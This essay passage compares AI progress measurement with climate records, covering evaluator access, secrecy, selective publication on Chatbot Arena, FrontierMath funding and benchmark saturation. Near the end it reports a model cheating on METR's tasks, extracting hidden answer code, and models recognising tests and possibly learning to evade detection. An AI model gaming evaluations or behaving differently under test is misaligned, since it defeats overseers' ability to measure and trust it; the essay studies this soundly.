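The assessors will see material that outsiders almost never see, such as source code and copies of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessment mainly as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Looking for misbehaviour during training and internal use goes well beyond that.

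OpenAI's outside assessors still can't see everything an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms with METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but METR's standard is fair to apply, given what Altman had promised.

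Apollo can publish something important it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. It is a sensible compromise because readers at least learn where evidence is missing, but they still can't check that evidence themselves.

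The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much invited researchers depend on the developer. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had affected some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Muir Russell's team could check the East Anglia temperature record from public data, so its work did not depend on being invited back.

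Even employee-like access wouldn't by itself produce an observational record, because each assessor studies a particular question at one company for a few weeks or months. Governments will get conclusions from this work, perhaps very important ones, but no series of numbers they can follow from year to year.

### Which reasons for secrecy apply to trends?

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. The details of a test for biological weapons could help somebody make such a weapon, which is why AISI keeps its own tests secret too. A description of how a company guards its models could help a thief. A rival that learned exactly how a developer trained its best model could save months of work and a lot of money. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about training data, because copyright owners may sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5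 billion.

Most of these reasons apply to detailed data rather than totals. A graph of the total compute that developers use each year would not reveal how to make a weapon or which copyrighted books they used. Usage data also raise concerns about customers' privacy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Privacy is a reason to combine the data before publishing them, but it does not justify keeping the totals secret.

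Trade secrecy is harder to dismiss because there are so few frontier developers. If three companies publish only their combined compute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. With two companies, each would learn the other's figure. Statistical offices face the same problem in industries with few firms, and they usually withhold such totals or merge them with others. Delaying publication would also help, but it would make the figures less current. If task lengths double every four months, a figure published six months late describes models whose successors can complete tasks nearly three times as long.

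In November 2026 OpenAI showed that a company can decide to bear this cost. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. The measure, log-perplexity, is:

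L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A better model assigns higher probabilities to those tokens, so its L is lower. L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the token that came next rose from 37% to 47%.

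Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The calculation excludes an internal model that appears on the graph. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also sees a gap between the latest released model and the internal one. Outsiders with only test scores could have guessed at this but not measured it.

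The data have the weaknesses one would expect when a single company keeps the record. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, which outsiders can't see. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp bend in the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Since the score is an average per token, this could shift the results even if the models predicted the text equally well. The steep part of the line covers less than a year, and no other developer's figures are available for comparison.

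Still, Pachocki indicates what such secrecy protects. He says competitors now have a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. A company that publishes a trend voluntarily can stop when the trend becomes embarrassing. Pachocki could decide differently next year, as AI21 Labs apparently did about its training compute.

### Climate treaties use self-reported figures too

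Governments calculate their own emissions, so it would be unfair to fault AI developers just for self-reporting. The important difference is that governments use methods they have all agreed on and submit their inventories for publication, so a foreign expert can ask why a country's figure for coal looks too low.

Outsiders can also check a country's emissions inventory against records that others keep. A country that burns more coal than it reports has to mine or import the extra coal, and exporters record what they sell. Some similar records exist for AI. Nvidia publishes its sales, and outsiders can combine these with power records to put an upper bound on the whole industry's computing without relying on developers' claims. But total sales don't show which companies used the chips to train models and which used them to serve customers, so a developer could understate its best model's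 training compute by a factor of three and outsiders couldn't detect it from the totals.

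## How do commercial interests affect the published numbers?

A company might report its training compute honestly even if it could understate it without detection. Whether governments should rely on that depends partly on what the company would gain by understating it. One could object that climate science also faced commercial pressure, and that the climate record survived even though oil companies had far more money than the people who measured CO2.

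### What Exxon's own scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming by the late 1970s. In January 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which tested the accuracy of those forecasts. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. The company's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

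The team ran two tests comparing each projection with the average of five temperature datasets, from the projection's year of publication to 2019. The first compared the warming per decade. The second accounted for actual greenhouse gas emissions, so that a projection wouldn't fail just because its author had misjudged how much coal and oil the world would burn. A projection passed if it matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

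Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Several were high and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The study's headline range of 63–83% comes from these two ways of counting. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19 °C in 18 academic and government projections from the period.

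A forecast with wide error bars passes such tests more easily, so the team also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures won't change. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the academic and government projections averaged 69%.

In public, however, the company's executives stressed what scientists didn't know. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of CO2 would differ from those of 450 ppm. A graph in an internal briefing from 1982 had put the difference in warming at 1.3 °C. An Exxon memo from 1988 had described the public strategy as emphasizing "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

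The researchers are not neutral. Two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These ties are a reason to check whether the researchers chose the executives' statements fairly. They matter less for the forecasts, because the documents are in public archives and anyone can compare the forecasts in them with the temperature record.

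Exxon could pay for advertisements that cast doubt on global warming, but it couldn't change the thermometer readings. AI developers produce many of the measurements of AI themselves and decide which ones to release, as if an oil company owned a large share of the weather stations and chose which readings to publish.

### Twenty-seven private entries

A company can mislead people with accurate measurements if it chooses which ones to publish. The best-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one for chess players. Leaving ties aside, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

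chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests and found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores, and publish only the one they liked. They counted 27 private versions entered between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

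Choosing the best of many scores biases the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of the same model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what Singh and colleagues got for some of their own entries. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real site, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories scored in between.

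LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the gap between the copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer with many entries can take advantage of this kind of chance variation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes a stronger objection to the paper's simulations, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Singh and colleagues also report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote.

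New votes remove luck, but not the advantage of a version that suits the site's visitors and is no better at anything else. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, which puzzled people who tried it and didn't find it that good. A likely reason, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". More votes for that version would not have measured the quality of the one the public could use.

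The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than its rivals. LMArena disputes six of their claims, but not the count of 27. One dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena says the share of open models was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything. When Singh and colleagues include models with downloadable parameters, their total is 38.6%.

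LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. Under rules LMArena published in September 2025, a newly released model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This corrects fairly well for scores that were high by luck. But developers can still test many versions, and the scores of those they withdraw stay private.

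Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply to their criticism did not address this request. NOAA similarly publishes the Mauna Loa readings it leaves out of its averages. If LMArena did the same with its scores, readers could see whether a top score was the best of two or the best of 27.

### Who owns FrontierMath?

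A developer can also pay for the test used to evaluate its models. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that appears in the charts of both international reports. The next month OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only after OpenAI's announcement that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath.

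Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, and it had needed permission even to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

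Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, says most contractors believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

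There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't, and an OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development. But a company can benefit from having a test without training on it. If it tries successive versions of a model on the problems and keeps whichever does best, it gets the same kind of advantage that Meta got from its 27 entries. Rival developers couldn't do this because they didn't have the questions or the answers.

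The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. A model that has memorised solutions should do much worse on problems whose solutions its developer never had.

With only fifty problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The test would therefore detect a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could fail to detect one with a modest unfair advantage. OpenAI also has the held-out questions, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

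Another safeguard is for outsiders to rerun the test. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. The gap has innocent explanations. The public version wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its version use more computation on each answer, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The rerun gave the public a better idea of the product they could use, but it couldn't settle whether the 25% was accurate.

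One of the competing AI companies owns the FrontierMath questions, so the Umeå researchers' term "developer-adjacent" fits these scores better than the name "Epoch AI" under a chart would suggest. A minister who sees only that name has no reason to suspect the connection. This doesn't make FrontierMath a bad test, and Epoch has used it to score many companies' models.

### When the company invents the measure

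For some subjects, the developer decides what to measure as well as what to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. That is probably right, but it means outsiders have to work with the companies' definitions.

The best-known figure in that document is that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. News outlets reported even this figure inconsistently. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

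Claude's share of a company's programming depends on whether it is measured in lines of code or in jobs completed. Suppose people and Claude each complete half of the jobs, but a person writes 20 lines for a typical job and Claude writes 80. Claude has then written 80% of the lines and done 50% of the jobs. If Claude's code becomes wordier next year, its share of the lines will rise even if it does no more of the work.

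Even if Claude writes a large share of the code, output also doesn't necessarily rise by as much. The Next Web notes that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If programmers had spent 40% of their time writing code and Claude reduced that to nothing, they would work 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast. Extra time spent reviewing would reduce the gain.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, an index of how far AI has automated the company's own research and development. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

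The models may overrate the work of other models. If they doubled every share, the true figure for August would be 13%, but the rise since February would still be real. A more serious problem would arise if Anthropic switched to a newer rating model that judged differently, because the resulting change in the ratings could be mistaken for progress. To guard against this, Anthropic could have several models of different generations, including a competitor's, rate the same sample of work, and publish how much they disagree. Outsiders would still depend on the company to choose the sample fairly.

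### Higher scores and lower risks

Developers gain from pushing some numbers up and others down. The table below is a rough guide based on these incentives, not on measured bias.

| Published figure | What usually helps the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for maths, coding or science | Higher | They attract customers and investors |
| Share of code written by its own model | Higher | It advertises the company's coding products |
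| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Lower | A high result can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release |
| Number of safety incidents | Lower | Incidents bring lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Training compute | Either | A huge run impresses investors, but one above a legal threshold brings extra duties |

These biases won't cancel out because they affect different figures. A government that relied on developers for all the figures could conclude that AI is both more useful and safer than it is.

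A company can make a model look more capable or less dangerous without publishing a false number. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task in 20% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company could report the best of ten attempts on a mathematics test and the average attempt on a test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The 89% would be more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

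Effort affects the numbers in the same way. Staff may spend weeks finding the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best mathematics, and much less time trying to get it to do something dangerous. A low score on the test of dangerous abilities may then show only that staff put little effort into it.

Companies have even more freedom when they estimate risks, because there is no agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent rules and commitments in Europe, California and elsewhere call on developers to assess severe risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" modelling without defining the term. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, and tiered disclosure that lets some readers see more than others. Independent evaluators could at least ask a company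 why it chose the method that gave the lower number.

Exaggerated capability claims are also easier to catch than understated risks. Maverick's users noticed within days that it didn't seem to deserve second place. A customer who uses a model to draft letters won't find out whether it can help someone attack a power grid, so a mistake about that risk could go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. Governments therefore need outside evidence most for the tests that show low risk.

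Companies sometimes have mixed incentives. Anthropic reported Claude's share of its code in the same document in which it called for a way to slow or pause AI development that countries could verify. A company can use the same figure to advertise a coding product and to warn about its consequences. A pause might also benefit a leading company by keeping its competitors behind, though Anthropic would have to stop as well. To work out which way a number might be biased, readers need to know what the company wanted it for as well as who published it.

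### Who pays the evaluators?

Outside evaluators can correct for some of these interests, but they need revenue too. LMArena began as an academic project and is now a business. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. These sales were running at $30 million a year in December 2025 and had more than tripled by June, according to The Next Web (2026).

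Some of the companies that LMArena publicly ranks are therefore its customers, or could be. Credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they rate, had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody has shown that paying LMArena improves a model's rank, and the public casts the votes. LMArena also publishes its method and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the ratings. But it decides how many private tests to allow and when to retire a model, and a large customer would have an interest in both decisions.

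METR has gone furthest in avoiding money from AI companies. It states on its website that it has not accepted funding from them and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI takes commissions from developers, including one for FrontierMath, but its *Support us* page says that it doesn't lobby or advocate for any particular AI policy.

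Refusing the companies' money makes it harder for an evaluator to hire. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff because its evaluators need to understand the latest models and safety arguments. A group that depends on donations will struggle to match the pay at a company with billions in revenue. If it hires people who used to work at the companies, or who may want to later, it brings back some of the conflict of interest that its funding rule was meant to prevent.

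Donors can have preferences too. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose name suggests a concern with threats to human survival, so a critic might suspect METR of favouring alarming results. METR's correction of March 2026 is evidence against this, because it lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons. METR also releases its code and test results, so critics can check the calculation for bias instead of inferring it from the list of donors.

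However, METR's funding rule can't give it access to a company's unreleased models. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four did so voluntarily, and any of them could refuse next time if it disliked the findings. METR and Redwood Research were concerned about this risk when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack. A legal right of access could solve that problem, but more donations wouldn't.

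## Can a record be kept when AI and its tests change within months?

Even if every developer gave METR permanent access and had no say over its findings, METR would struggle to keep a record like the one from Mauna Loa. Last year's time horizon describes models that have since been replaced, and the tasks used to measure it may be too easy for the newer ones. Researchers also have little theory for predicting what next year's models will do. Publishing more often would keep the figures current, but it wouldn't make the tasks harder or improve the theory.

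### How fast a figure goes out of date

If a quantity doubles every T months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of:

2^(t/T)

If AI time horizons double every four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 2.8, and a year-old figure by a factor of 8. If they double every seven months, the factors are 1.8 and 3.3. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by 2.68 ppm in 2025, or about 0.6%, so a year-old reading is still good enough for most purposes. Climate.us' *Highlights from ‘State of the Climate in 2025’* (2026) puts carbon dioxide at 53% above its pre-industrial level, an increase that a time horizon doubling every four months reaches in less than eleven weeks.

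A government could also decide how often to measure based on the error it can tolerate. If it can accept a figure 20% below the true value, it needs a new time horizon measurement about every six weeks at the faster rate, or every ten weeks at the slower one. For CO2, it could wait about 35 years between measurements.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 shows the effect. The table sets three of its values beside later ones.

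| Subject | February 2026 report | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time | Just over two hours | About 16 hours (METR, May 2026) |
| FrontierMath | Even odds of 55% by 2027 on undergraduate-level problems | 98% on the hardest problems (OpenAI, September 2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | Over 80% | Around 95% (UN AI panel, July 2026) |

The report's time horizon apparently came from a six-month-old model. In *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, tdo (2025) gives METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same values. Multiplying 2 hours 17 minutes by 2.8 gives about six and a half hours for February, which is between METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the latter released that month.

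The 16 hours in the table is for Claude Mythos, and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes the alarm it caused. It is seven times the value in the safety report, but part of the increase comes from METR changing its tasks and raising GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. From that revised value, the increase is about 4.5-fold in nine months. A four-month doubling time would give 4.8-fold, and the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues used would give only 2.4-fold.

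Forecasts go out of date as well. OpenAI reported that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on FrontierMath. Even if that figure were far off, the experts' forecast for 2027 would still be wrong.

Results from real work seem to age more slowly or just as fast, depending on the success rate. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. With METR's formula, and taking typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, these results imply:

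| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length doubled about every five months at the 50% success level, close to METR's rate, but hardly changed at 80%. This helps explain why Naam, who uses the 80% level, finds much slower growth than the forecasts when looking at the same company. The 80% values are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, a government that needs AI to work reliably may find last year's figure less out of date than the 50% horizon suggests.

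### How tests wear out

A benchmark is most informative when models get about half of it right. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a model that improves in equal steps might score 50% on a benchmark, then 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The last step is as large an improvement as the first, but it adds only about one percentage point, and a few ambiguous questions could hide it. A chart of these scores would make progress appear to slow down when it hadn't.

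When a test becomes too easy for AI models, researchers need a harder one, and its scores don't continue the old series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast 2027 scores on benchmarks that haven't been written yet. It also notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension test while remaining useless for most tasks. A test can therefore stop being a useful measure of progress long before models master the skill it is named after.

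METR's task suite shows how saturation affects a time horizon. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. According to METR (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of growth if the time horizon doubles every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

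Marcus objects that the suite has become too easy only for measuring the 50% horizon, and that METR could require a success rate of 80% or 95% instead. He is right that this would keep the suite useful for longer. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so METR could use the same tasks for roughly 13 more months if horizons double every four months. Measuring the 95% horizon would extend their use further, but faulty tasks would matter more, because if one task in twenty has a mistake that makes it impossible, even a perfect model can't score above 95%.

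The tests that are easiest to score may also stop being useful soonest. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct, so developers can train models on similar problems through reinforcement learning. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Tests of that kind of work may stay useful for longer. METR's November 2026 tests include some tasks of this kind, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse on them than people.

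### From 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 remained a hard test for AI models for about six months. The benchmark, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to work out its goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also scored 99.9% the same day.

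The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that presents a test to a model and passes back its answers. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

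| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether a benchmark is still usable can depend on the conditions under which it is run. With the Provider Adapter, the benchmark is saturated and hardly distinguishes a model that reasons at length from one that doesn't reason at all. With the Standard harness, the same games still clearly separate the reasoning settings, although the low setting oddly did worse than no reasoning.

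OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been doing badly in July. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated what Sol could do. The argument was in the company's interest, but ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what customers could get from a model with its maker's own features.

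Many readers saw only a comparison of scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news reports had widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise. Climate researchers face the same problem when they compare sea temperatures taken from buckets with those taken in ships' engine rooms.

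ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to remain a useful measure for longer than the scores, because it thought models might solve the games but need many more moves than people. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It is already looking for the next kind of test.

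### One model, three time horizons

Even a test that is hard enough can give several results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

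| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. At a doubling every four months, that equals about a year and a half of progress. The middle interval extends up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR.

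METR's usual rule is sensible, since somebody who asks for working software doesn't want a program that passes the tests by cheating. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This was reasonable, but the time horizon was supposed to be evidence of that trend. If researchers use the trend to decide which measurements to believe, they may be slow to notice when it changes.

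Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, whereas sampling air doesn't change its CO2 content. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to catch, but warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded cheating could therefore mean either that models had improved or that the tests had stopped detecting it.

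### Does an hour always mean the same thing?

A part per million of CO2 means the same today as it did in 1958, when Keeling's analyser gave its first reading, and the 2021 correction to the scale changed the values by less than 0.05%.

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose, even though nobody had altered the models.

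Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a deeper problem with METR's formula, which assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

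This doesn't account for the recent acceleration. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of the easy part of the curve between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, at 40 minutes, so growth in those years looks faster than it should. The rise since then happened on the steeper part, so it is probably more impressive than it looks when measured in hours.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results with more realistic errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads one degree too high still measures warming correctly.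 The author says an AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to better people, which would make those tasks look shorter and could distort the growth rate.

### What physics adds to a projection

Climate scientists can project future temperatures because physics connects the causes of warming with its effects. CO2 absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. Each doubling of its concentration adds roughly the same heating, about 4 watts per square metre, and the surface warms until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the eventual warming from a doubling at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The range is based on physics, but it is wide, mainly because clouds are hard to model.

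The same reasoning lets researchers divide a trend into its causes. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put CO2 emissions at about 43 billion tonnes in 2025, including those from changes in land use. Ten years at that rate would give:

430 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.19 °C

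Forster and colleagues estimate that people are warming the planet by 0.27 °C per decade. Part of this warming comes from greenhouse gases other than CO2 and from cleaner air, since some pollution reflects sunlight and cools the surface. A government can use this to work out roughly what would happen if the world cut CO2 but not methane.

Climate scientists also get an early warning from physics. The Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the solar energy that arrives and the energy that returns to space, shows that heat is building up and that more warming is likely (CleanTechnica, 2026). Forster and colleagues found that the imbalance had more than doubled since 1976–1995.

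AI forecasters have nothing as dependable. Data centres under construction show how much computing power developers will soon have, but nobody can work out from this what a model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues describe how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

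METR's line fits past results well, but the fit doesn't explain why the line has that slope or when the slope might change. The safety report compares its four scenarios for 2030 with historical trends whose later course could not have been predicted from their early data alone. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its early breakthroughs. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially.

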